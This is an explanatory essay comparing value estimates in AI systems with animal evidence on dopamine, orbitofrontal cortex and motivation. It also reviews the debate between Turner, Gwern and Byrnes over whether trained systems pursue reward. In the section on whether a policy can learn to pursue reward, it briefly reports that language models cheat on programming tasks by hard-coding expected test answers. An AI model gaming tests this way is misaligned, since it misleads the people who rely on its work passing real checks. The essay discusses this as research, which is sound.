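Even a perfectly clean change to these neurons would not settle the third claim, because neither probe compares the options open to the model. The value probe estimates V for the text so far. Just before the model writes the next token, that estimate is the same whether the token will be "42" or "32", so it can't rank them. To compare the two, the model would also need estimates for the states that follow each token. The dopamine probe is applied to a paragraph the model has already written, so it scores only the option taken.

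Either signal could still affect behaviour in other ways. A low value at the start might lead to a longer, more careful solution, and a sudden drop might make the model more likely to go back and correct a line. Either effect would count as decision-time use if researchers showed that the value information itself caused it.

### Planning without explicit search

Stronger evidence that a network can consider future actions without a search program comes from outside language models, in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which has no explicit model of the puzzle and runs no MCTS. Its network has three layers with memory and updates them three times before each move. Earlier work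 had found that DRC agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban and solve more levels when they get extra time before moving.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the 8×8 board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes used only the activations at that square, and they did far better than similar probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes a step was missing.

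As the network ran, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the routes became better predictions of its later moves.

The researchers then used the probe to change the agent's route. They built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the matching direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

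| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is better evidence of causation than a drop in accuracy, because damage to a network can easily make it fail but is unlikely to make the agent solve the puzzle by the route the researchers chose. However, the random patterns also led the agent to take that route fairly often, so the relevant measure is the difference between the paired rows. That difference is smallest for the box's path in layer 1, at about 25 points.

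Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their probes and interventions measure whether the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is mostly a set of examples. In one, the agent's network starts to form a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one because the direct route can't work. In another, the network switches which target a box will go to.

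The network might do this by predicting a return for each route and keeping the route with the highest. It might instead extend routes square by square and suppress any that run into a wall, without computing their values. Either method would produce the same examples. The Sokoban agent therefore shows that a system without explicit search can use internal plans to choose moves, but not that it compares those plans by value.

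It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. They also cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found look-ahead in a chess network. In these games, plans can follow the layout of the board, which makes them easier to find, but a half-written proof has no such layout. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

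Their method suggests a better experiment for language models. Suppose a model has written "17 + 25 =" and researchers have found separate activations that predict success after "42" and after "32". If the model compares options by value, raising only the estimate for "32" should make that token more probable, and lowering it should make it less probable. The model should still add equally well when tested in other ways. Xu and colleagues propose targeted steering of the neurons they identified as a next step. This could test whether value affects behaviour, but testing whether the model compares options would first require finding a separate value estimate for each one.

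## Do animals use predicted value to choose, to learn, or both?

Animals use predicted value both to choose and to learn, though not always in the same part of the brain. Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, contributes to both. In rats, one study found a brain region whose value signals support learning without directly driving choice. In monkeys, interfering with the region of the same name changed what the animals chose. The clearest evidence that animals use predicted value when choosing comes from rats that had learned to avoid a cue. When deprived of salt, they approached it before they had any chance to learn that it was now worth approaching.

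### Dopamine as a teaching signal

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the TD error, the change in predicted reward plus any reward just received. Their evidence came from monkeys that learned to expect a drop of juice after a cue. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, they fired less at the moment it was due.

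TD errors follow the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and nothing predicts the cue. Before learning, the cue has a value of 0, so the error is 0 at the cue and 1 at the juice. After learning, the cue has a value of 1. The error is then 1 at the cue, where the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error at the time it was expected is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

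Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error to test whether the signal causes learning, which a matching pattern alone can't prove. Rats that already expect sugar after one cue normally learn little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the sugar doesn't surprise them and the TD error is near 0. When the researchers used light to excite dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand during hyperdopaminergic states in rats* cites this experiment as support for dopamine's teaching role.

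### Dopamine and present behaviour

Several researchers argue that dopamine affects what an animal does now, as well as serving as a teaching signal that changes what it does later. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) proposed that dopamine produces incentive salience, the quality that makes a reward or its cue attractive and worth pursuing. They rejected the views that it produces the pleasure of a reward or learning about rewards. Experiments like Steinberg's make it hard to maintain that dopamine has no role in learning, but the case for incentive salience doesn't depend on that claim.

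*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to earlier work by the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra held that a cue for food takes on some of the food's power to motivate. Toates added that this power depends on the state of the body, so the smell of cooking attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one.

Niv and colleagues (2007) linked dopamine to the speed of action. Suppose that acting within time τ costs C/τ in effort, and that each second of delay forgoes the average reward rate R. The total cost, C/τ + Rτ, is lowest at

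τ = √(C/R)

If rewards come four times as often, the animal should act twice as fast. Niv and colleagues suggested that the slowly changing background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate. Hamid and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in rats and found that it followed both the recent reward rate and, from second to second, the estimated value of future reward. Artificially raising dopamine made the rats readier to start work immediately and more likely to repeat the choice they had just made.

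In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) tested the motivating role causally. In this kind of experiment, rats learn separately that a sound predicts food and that pressing a lever produces food. When the sound later plays while the lever is available, they press more, although they have never experienced the two together. Halbout and colleagues gave dopamine neurons an engineered receptor that let a drug inhibit them. With the neurons inhibited, the sound raised lever pressing less, but the rats still went to collect food. The rats had learned about the sound and the lever before the drug took effect, so the drug changed how they used what they had already learned.

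### Why recordings alone can't separate the roles

After training, the TD error at an unexpected cue equals the cue's value. A burst of dopamine at the cue could therefore represent an error that updates earlier predictions, a value that makes the animal act, or both.

Dopamine that stays high while an animal approaches a predictable reward looks more like a motivation signal than a TD error, because a fully learned prediction should leave no error. Kato and Morita (2016), in *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation*, show that errors can persist if learned values fade. Suppose an animal passes through three places on the way to a reward of 1. Each visit corrects a place's value by a tenth of the TD error, and each value fades by 1% between visits. Learning and forgetting balance when the values are about 0.75, 0.83 and 0.91. The TD error then stays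 at 0.08 or 0.09 at every step, however many trips the animal makes. In their simulations, forgetting also made the animal reach its goal faster. Sustained dopamine could therefore be a TD error and still go with stronger motivation.

Results also depend on where researchers measure dopamine. According to *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand*, Mohebi and colleagues found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine, rose with expected reward, but the firing of the midbrain neurons did not vary with reward probability. Local control of release could let the accumbens receive a motivating signal that doesn't appear in the neurons' firing.

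More dopamine doesn't always mean more willingness to work, either. The same paper cites an experiment in which exciting dopamine neurons at the moment of reward made rats less sensitive to a rising work requirement. The paper's own title reports the opposite, that demand for sugar was more sensitive to the work required when dopamine activity was high.

### A task that separates learning from choosing

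Dopamine signals changes in value, so measuring it doesn't show where the brain stores the values themselves or how it uses them. One candidate region is the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes. Many of its neurons respond to expected reward, but in most experiments an animal chooses among the same items it is learning about, so it is hard to tell whether the brain uses these responses to choose, to learn, or both.

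Miller and colleagues used a task in which rats choose between one pair of ports and learn about another. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice lights up the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and the other choice reverses these probabilities. The rat must then enter the lit port, so it has no choice at this stage. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these reward probabilities swap without warning.

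In the model that best fitted the rats' behaviour, a rat learns a value V for each outcome port and calculates the value of each choice port c from them:

Q(c) = Σ P(o|c)V(o)

Here P(o|c) is the probability that choice c leads to outcome port o. Suppose both ports have a value of 0.5, and the rat makes the choice that leads left 80% of the time. This time it ends up on the right and gets water, which raises the right port's value to, say, 0.7 and lowers the left's to 0.3. The choice it made now has a value of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and the other has a value of 0.62. A rat that plans should switch, even though its last choice led to water. All 19 rats showed this pattern of planning, along with a tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever the result.

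The researchers recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats over 51 sessions. They obtained 477 units, each the activity of a single neuron or a small group of neurons. For each unit, they tested whether firing varied with a given value after accounting for the rat's choices, rewards and the other values. About 1% of units would have passed this test by chance.

| Value | Role in the model | Share of units, at their peak |
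|---|---|---|
| Outcome port the rat visited | Learning | 36% |
| Difference between the two choice ports | Choosing | 7% |
| Choice port the rat selected | Possibly choosing | 13% |

All three signals were small. Across all units, the value of the outcome port explained at most 0.82% of the variation in firing that the other variables left unexplained, and neither choice-related value explained more than 0.29%. The difference between the signals held in several alternative analyses. Weak signals can still affect behaviour, however, so a causal test was needed in addition to the recordings.

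### Silencing the region

In nine other rats, Miller and colleagues gave orbitofrontal neurons a protein that silences them under light. They silenced the region while the rat was at the outcome port, from when it left the port until its next choice, or during both periods. Silencing during the first period or both made the next choice depend less on planning. Silencing during the second period alone had no detectable effect. Light had no significant effect in four rats without the protein.

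The timing suggests a role in learning, but it isn't decisive. A rat could settle on its next choice while still at the outcome port, and silencing would then disrupt a choice during what looks like a learning period. The researchers therefore weakened one part of their model at a time and compared the results with the rats' behaviour. To do this, they wrote the learning rule as

V ← α₁V + α₂R + (1 − α₁ − α₂)m

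where R is the latest reward, 1 or 0, and m is the average reward from choosing at random. The old value V is the model's memory of earlier rewards, and α₁ sets how much of that memory survives the update.

With α₁ = 0.6, α₂ = 0.4 and m = 0.5, a visit without water changes an old value of 0.8 to 0.48 and an old value of 0.2 to 0.12, a difference of 0.36. Halving α₁ makes the new values 0.39 and 0.21, which halves the difference due to earlier rewards. Getting water on the latest visit would still add 0.4. Weakening α₁ is therefore recognizable in later choices, because earlier rewards affect them less while the latest reward affects them as much as before.

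| What is weakened | Influence of the latest outcome | Influence of earlier outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice values, in the model | Falls | Falls |
| Latest reward in learning, in the model | Falls | Unchanged |
| Old value in learning, in the model | Unchanged | Falls |
| Orbitofrontal activity in rats, outcome period | No significant change | Falls |

The rats' behavior matched the model in which the old value contributed less to learning. Miller and colleagues conclude that the region supplies expected value to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, and that this process updates the values that drive choice. The match depends partly on finding no significant change in one influence in only nine rats, so a small effect on choice is still possible.

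In the best model, rats compare computed values before every choice, and the model fits much worse without that component. The result suggests that this comparison doesn't depend on the orbitofrontal cortex, not that rats choose without using predicted value. The experiment doesn't identify where the comparison happens.

### Evidence that monkeys choose with it

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, reached a different conclusion in monkeys. Two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, A and B, which appeared on a screen one after the other. The researchers modelled the probability of choosing B as

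Φ(η log[q_B/(ρq_A)])

leaving out a term for the order of the offers. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, q_A and q_B are the amounts, and ρ is how many drops of B are worth one drop of A. The steepness η is how consistently the monkey picks the better offer. Say ρ is 2 and the monkey can have one drop of A or four of B. It picks B 98% of the time if η is 3, but 92% if η is 2.

In an earlier experiment by Ballesta and colleagues, currents of 25 microamperes or more biased monkeys' choices in ways that suggested a change in the offers' value. The 2022 experiment used only 5 to 15 microamperes, too weak to spread far from the electrode. This current lowered η when applied during the second offer, but not during the first. Stimulation during the second offer didn't change ρ or the preference for the first or second offer. Since monkeys can compare the two juices only after seeing both,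 the researchers infer that the current disturbed the comparison. Error rates and response times didn't change, which counts against a general loss of motivation.

In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) found signals suited to comparing the values of two offers. Two monkeys saw the offers in sequence, each combining an amount of liquid with an amount of work. When the second offer appeared, the difference in value between the offers best explained the firing of 22% of the 256 recorded neurons. By the time of the choice, that share had fallen to 5%, and the share that followed the value of the chosen offer had risen from 7% to 21%.

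Researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into a brain region where they had found value signals in monkeys. The monkeys then took longer to choose and picked the worse offer more often, but only when the two offers were close in value. The region therefore matters for close comparisons, but the monkeys can make easy ones without it.

A single region can also carry signals for both uses. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from monkeys that could hold their gaze for several seconds to earn juice or look away to refuse. Individual neurons often responded to a mixture of the offer's size, the monkey's choice and the reward it now expected, but different weighted sums of the population's activity recovered each quantity separately. One part of the brain could therefore read the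 offer's value from this activity to choose, while another could read the expected reward to learn from it. Kimmel and colleagues didn't disturb the neurons, so they couldn't test whether either happens.

### Species, tasks and rival theories

Results differ among monkey studies, not only between rats and monkeys. *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (Walton, Behrens and colleagues, 2010) found a learning problem in three monkeys with orbitofrontal damage. The monkeys chose among three pictures whose chances of reward changed over time. If they had picked picture A many times and then tried picture B, a reward for B made them more likely to return to A, as though they had credited the reward to their recent run of choices. But Miller and colleagues cite later work that used a method that spares nerve fibres passing through the region. That work found the problem after damage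 to a neighbouring area, but not after orbitofrontal damage.

Rodent studies do not all agree either. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues had mice choose between juices and found that silencing the lateral orbital area, part of the orbitofrontal cortex, severely disrupted their choices. Ballesta and colleagues explain that the mice fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice or licking on one side. But Miller and colleagues cite experiments with rats in which silencing the orbitofrontal cortex left choices between flavours intact, though it stopped the rats from changing their preferences after they had eaten their fill of one flavour.

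Miller and colleagues consider the possibility that the region helps revise a plan of action whenever new information arrives. In their task, this revision happens after an outcome and looks like learning. When an animal sees two new offers, it happens just before the choice and looks like deciding. This would explain much of the conflict between these results, but it also makes the region's role harder to test, because the timing of an effect no longer shows whether it reflects choosing or learning.

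Some researchers doubt that value is the right description of what the region represents. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews two leading theories. According to value theory, the region represents how good the options are. In task state theory, it represents the structure of the situation, including facts that an animal can't see and must infer, such as which of two pictures currently leads to a reward.

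Each theory is hard to reconcile with some findings. Animals with orbitofrontal damage can still learn which new objects bring reward, which is surprising if the region stores or computes value. Some of its neurons also track the current rule, which isn't a value. Against task state theory, monkeys with extensive damage to the region could still follow a hidden strategy of choosing pictures from one group four times before switching to another. Miller and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with a narrow version of this theory. In their task, the hidden fact is which outcome port is currently more rewarding, and the neural signal closest to the animal's belief about this was weak and brief.

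Barack notes that some value theorists respond by separating value for choice from value for learning and treating evidence about one as irrelevant to the other. The distinction is reasonable, and the two-step task shows that experiments can measure it. It is a problem only if researchers use it to set aside inconvenient results without testing which kind of value the neurons carry. Barack also describes a partial compromise, in which the central part of the region sets or updates the values of task states that other areas represent.

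### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The strongest evidence for decision-time use avoids the question of which region does what. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a change in the body can reverse an animal's response to a cue before it learns anything new. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who wrote the 1998 review.)

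In one experiment, 12 rats were trained with three metal levers that slid into the cage. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered salt water about three times as salty as seawater straight into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats didn't need to press the levers. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

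After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever within seconds of its first appearance, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the injections hadn't simply made them more active. Most rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues near the end of the cue, as rats do when something tastes good.

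Later that day the researchers delivered the salt water again, and the rats now reacted as if they liked it. But tasting it didn't make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost most of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water since the test.

### Why a stored value isn't enough

Suppose the rat's brain stored one number for the salt lever, learned by TD updates, and that the number was −1 at the end of training. With no updates since then, it would still have been −1 when the lever appeared on the test day, and the rat should have backed away. Even if each appearance had come with salt water, now worth +1, and each update had closed a tenth of the gap, the number would have turned positive only after seven pairings, but the rats approached the lever without any.

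Storing a separate value for each bodily state doesn't explain this result, because the rats had never been short of sodium before and so couldn't have learned a value for that state. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the cue brought back a memory of the salty taste, and that the brain evaluated this taste according to the body's current needs. The rat had already learned what the lever predicts, and it worked out how much that was worth when it saw the lever.

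They describe the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which Zhang, Berridge and others published in 2009. In simplified form, the cue's motivational value is

r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is the learned value of what the cue predicts, V(s′) is the value of the state that follows, and κ reflects the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the learned value stands. If r is −2 and nothing of value follows, raising κ to 55 adds about 4 and makes the cue worth +2. Multiplying r by κ couldn't do this, because a negative number times a positive one stays negative.

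The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why it was selective. Adding 4 to the value of every cue would have made the third lever attractive too. The change has to apply only to cues for salt, so the memory of what each lever predicts explains most of the selectivity.

Some decisions adjust more slowly. Robinson and Berridge discuss earlier experiments in which newly salt-deprived rats had to taste salt in that state before they would perform actions that had previously produced it. They suggest that these rats relied on remembered values of their actions, and that a distinct cue makes an immediate change possible. Approaching a lever is simpler than choosing between two options, so the lever experiment is better evidence that current value drives behaviour than that rats compare alternatives.

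It isn't clear how much of this depends on dopamine. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and the sodium shortage together increased a marker of neural activity in several reward regions, including the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. The marker doesn't show that this activity caused the approach. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt-deprived rats wanted salt just as much after researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens. That experiment tested appetite for salt itself, so dopamine could still affect how strongly a cue attracts the rats.

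### Does dopamine teach, motivate or set the pace of learning?

Satiety experiments show that dopamine signals can also change faster than ordinary TD learning allows. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats eat their fill of either food pellets or sugar solution, then offered them a choice between the two. Dopamine release in the accumbens fell for the reward they had just eaten. After a meal of pellets, it rose for sugar. The usual pattern returned when the rats were hungry again.

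In those tests the rats still received the rewards, so they could have learned from them. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) examined the response to cues alone. After rats had eaten their fill, food cues immediately triggered less dopamine release, with no further pairing of cue and food. It made no difference whether the rats had filled up on the food the cue predicted or on another food. This is the reverse of the salt experiment, since the cue lost value instead of gaining it, and here the change was measured in dopamine itself.

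The dopamine signal could still be a TD error used for learning, because if the brain recalculates a cue's value when the animal is full, the TD error at the cue shrinks too. But the finding rules out a signal that depends only on values stored from past rewards.

A third proposal is that dopamine sets the learning rate, written η in the TD update. A learning rate determines only the size of a change, while an error also determines its direction. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) followed mice as they learned that a cue predicted water. Mice with larger dopamine responses to the first rewards later showed better-adapted behaviour, but not stronger signs of having learned the cue's value. A model in which dopamine controls how fast the policy changes explained the effects of altering dopamine better than a model in which it acts as an error in predicted value. Steinberg's result fits the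 error account more naturally, and dopamine may do different things in different brain regions or at different stages of training.

Animals therefore use predicted value both to choose and to learn. The salt-deprived rats acted on a value they could not have learned from reward, and the rats in the two-step task needed an earlier prediction to learn properly from each new outcome. A rat in that task can do both within seconds, updating the value of an outcome port and then using the updated value to choose next.

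## Does use at decision time make a machine's value estimate more like motivation?

Using a value estimate to choose actions makes it more like motivation in one respect, because the estimate affects what the system does now. Motivation in animals also changes with the body's needs, sets how hard an animal works, and keeps changing as the animal learns. Using an estimate to choose actions doesn't by itself give it any of these properties.

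### Four marks of motivation

The animal experiments suggest four marks to look for in a machine's value estimate:

- It affects the present choice, which is what the alteration test measures.
- It changes at once with bodily need, as when rats short of salt approached a lever they had learned to avoid.
- It sets effort. Animals work faster or longer when they expect more reward.
- It is tied to continuing learning, so the outcome of one choice changes the estimates behind later ones.

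The table applies these marks to three systems as people normally run them after training. The PPO entries describe the value head trained alongside the policy.

| Mark | AlphaZero in a match | Decoding guided by a PRM | Language model trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects the present choice | Yes | Yes, among sampled candidates | No |
| Changes at once with need | No | No | No |
| Sets effort | In part | In part | No |
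| Tied to continuing learning | Only in training | No | Only in training |

Changing AlphaZero's value output can change its move. Changing a process reward model's scores can change which unfinished solutions the search keeps, though it can't add a step that the language model never sampled. Changing the PPO value head's output has no effect on the text being generated. The policy itself may contain value information, but experiments on value neurons haven't isolated the effect of that information.

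None of the three estimates changes with need. AlphaZero's value head learned to predict one fixed reward, the result of the game. If its owner now needed only a draw, the program couldn't reinterpret the same values to find drawn positions, because a value of 0 can mean either a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. Its developers would have to train a new value head. Likewise, a PRM trained to predict correct answers will rank solutions by correctness even if the user now cares more about a short answer.

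A builder could add this mark to the maze robot. Suppose the robot runs on a battery and one door leads to a charger. The robot predicts what is behind each door and calculates what that is worth when it chooses. The exit is worth 0.5, and the charger is worth 1 minus the battery level. At 90% charge the charger is worth 0.1, so the robot heads for the exit. At 20% the charger is worth 0.8, so the robot goes to recharge, without any new training. A value head that isn't used at decision time couldn't redirect the robot this way, so a machine can't have this mark without the first, though it can have the first without this one.

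A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion among AI researchers and others, points out that a system can also act on its current need without planning, if that need is among its inputs and the system generalizes well from its training. The salt-deprived rats are hard to explain this way, because they had never been short of salt before.

AlphaZero's values partly direct its search, because moves with higher average values get more simulations. AlphaGo Zero also resigned when its values fell below a threshold, which looks a little like giving up. But the values don't determine the total number of simulations. In its training games, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, whether the position was balanced or nearly won. PRM-guided beam search also uses scores to divide a fixed budget. Neither method's value estimate takes into account the amount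 of computation used, whereas an animal that works for food weighs the reward against its own tiredness and lost time.

The last mark depends on whether training is still going on. The essay *Two notions of a goal* notes that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off optimizes only its actions, while people learn and act at the same time. During self-play, AlphaZero uses its value head to choose moves, and the results of those games are used to train the value head. In a match, the weights stay fixed. The averages in the search tree still change, but mostly because the program evaluates more imagined positions. Developers normally train a PRM on solutions they have already collected, so it doesn't learn from the choices it guides.

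The first and fourth marks can therefore occur separately. PPO's value head is trained on outcomes but isn't used to choose actions. During a match, AlphaZero uses its value head to choose moves, but the head is no longer being trained. In self-play, AlphaZero's value head is both used to choose moves and trained on the results, which makes it the closest of these cases to an animal.

### Does a trained system pursue reward?

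Motivation is also directed at something, and people disagree about whether that is reward in a trained system. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that it usually isn't. He was writing about methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly.

Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner argues that training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing rubbish and moving the arm towards it, and that none of these has to represent reward. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers the reward directly, it won't press the button unless training has also given it a tendency to seek reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

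The AI writer Gwern Branwen replied that this leaves out the most important systems, those that plan. Turner answered that his conclusion also holds for AlphaZero, because its search relies on a learned evaluator that might score highly something that went along with winning in training, such as capturing pieces. He agreed that a search would optimize reward if it scored its endpoints with the reward itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target* grew out of this exchange and links to it.

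Gwern responded that search corrects the evaluator's errors. In a large enough tree, every line ends in a real win or loss, so the network is only a cache of approximate answers that saves the search some work. He also pointed out that Go programs using MCTS give up territory when they are ahead if this makes the win safer. They do this because the search passes back only wins and losses, not the size of the lead.

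Each side is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose every line of play after a move loses, for a reward of −1, but the value head assigns 0.6 to the positions along the way. The search makes ten evaluations, some using the value head and some using the result at the end of a game.

| Evaluations that reach the end of the game | Average value of the move |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.44 |
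| 5 of 10 | −0.2 |
| 9 of 10 | −0.84 |

As Gwern argues, the move's value approaches the true reward when the search reaches more endings. Early in a long game, the search reaches almost no endings, so the program relies on the learned estimate. Turner suggested that the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search while the system runs.

Real searches can stop far short of the limit Gwern describes. Even with ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack. On some simple chain-shaped problems, the number of simulations that searches like AlphaGo's need can grow as a double exponential of the chain's length (2^(2^n) exceeds four billion when n is 5). In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) study the gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, where they can check AlphaZero's moves against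 exact solutions.

The surrendered territory is consistent with both views. A value head trained on wins and losses predicts the chance of winning, so a program that steers by predicted value will give up territory too. A better test would change the reward and leave the value head alone. If someone edited the search so that a lost game counted as 1 and a won game as −1, AlphaZero would probably open the game much as before, because its value head would still give high values to positions that lead to wins. Near the end, the search would reach finished games and start to steer towards losing. The same test can't be run on a deployed PPO model, because it has no reward input to edit.

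### Can a policy learn to pursue reward?

A policy trained without search might still learn to track reward on its own. One answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses this using a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If the rewards swap after training ends, it keeps choosing left forever.

A network with memory can receive its past rewards as input and be trained on a task with two levers whose payoffs occasionally swap. After a swap, the trained network might pick the wrong lever about five times, get nothing, and then change to the other one, even though its weights stay fixed. Training has produced a second learning process inside the network that responds to reward. So even a policy-gradient method can produce a system that adjusts its behaviour to get reward, provided the system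 can observe rewards and needed to use them in training.

The example shows that this can happen, not that PPO-trained language models do it. These models often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by hard-coding the answers a test expects. Critics of Turner take such cheating as evidence that the models pursue reward. Turner considers it an unintended way of completing the task rather than a sign that they want the reward signal. Cheating is expected under both explanations, so it can't show by itself which is right. It would be more informative to let a model choose between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting reward.

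Turner has since become less confident about language models. They learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their existing reasoning about reward. He still expects that ordinary training alone won't produce a model that puts reward first.

### Planning with learned values

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, takes a position between Turner's and Gwern's. He argues that when a planner evaluates a possible future, it usually can't look up the reward, because the event hasn't happened. It uses a learned value function instead, so it plans towards whatever that function rates highly. His example is AlphaZero, which works this way except when a game is about to end.

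He argues that more general systems would have to work this way. Suppose an AI has a vague idea for a new kind of microscope. It is hard to see how anyone could write a reward rule to score that idea, but a learned value function could score it. Gwern expects learned values to converge on the true reward. Byrnes doubts that they must, because an AI acting in the world would have too many possible actions to try them all, its surroundings would keep changing, and it couldn't undo some of its mistakes.

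Byrnes's account of the brain makes the same separation. The cortex holds a model of the world, while the value function is in the striatum, a deeper structure that includes the nucleus accumbens. Byrnes thinks it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when those things have positive valence, his term for the value function's learned rating. Someone can know that heroin would be intensely rewarding and still not want it, because that knowledge is in their world model and the drug hasn't trained their value function.

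This separates predicting reward from being motivated by the prediction. A language model that can describe exactly what its reward model favours may still have no tendency to write that way. Byrnes's value function has the first and fourth marks, since it drives action and keeps learning.

People sometimes knowingly act against their values, as when someone trying to quit smoking lights a cigarette, so whatever drives their actions from moment to moment can't simply be what they value. This is an objection to likening value estimates to values in the sense of considered judgements. But the smoker's craving is still motivation, and a value estimate that drives action resembles the craving more than the judgement.

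### Emotions as value functions

In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, what the machine-learning counterpart of emotion is. Sutskever answered, "It should be some kind of a value function thing." He added that he didn't think there was a great analogy, because value functions don't currently play a prominent role in what researchers build.

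Sutskever's example was a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. He still spoke well and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hardcoded. This claim is weaker than saying that emotions are value functions, and it is more relevant to the second mark, because a signal that modulates value can change what an animal wants without new learning. Sutskever was unsure whether hunger counts as an emotion, and said that it guides people badly where food is plentiful.

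His technical examples are all about training. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake before the game is over. A model that gives up on a line of reasoning after a thousand steps can learn to avoid it without waiting for a graded answer. Later he told Patel that value functions will make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that researchers could get the same results more slowly without them.

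The man with brain damage is a poor match for a value estimate used only in training. If emotions only made learning faster, losing them as an adult should not have changed how he already made choices, just as deleting the critic after training leaves a PPO policy unchanged. His trouble choosing socks suggests that he lost something he had been using to make decisions. But the case is weak evidence, because Sutskever told it from memory without naming a study, and the injury may also have damaged other abilities.

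### What theories of desire imply

Philosophers disagree about whether desire is essentially tied to action or to learning, so their theories differ on which value estimates resemble desire. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) gives a well-known account based on action, in which to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. AlphaZero fits this description, since its moves would lead to wins if its predictions were right.

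On this account, the value head by itself looks more like a belief, because it only forecasts the result. If the selection rule were reversed so that the program chose the moves with the lowest values, the same forecasts would make it play to lose. Any desire for winning must therefore belong to the estimate and the selection rule together. A value head discarded after training is not part of the system's present dispositions, but the policy it helped to train may still be disposed to bring about the results that earned reward. On this view, then, a system can have something like a desire without a value estimate.

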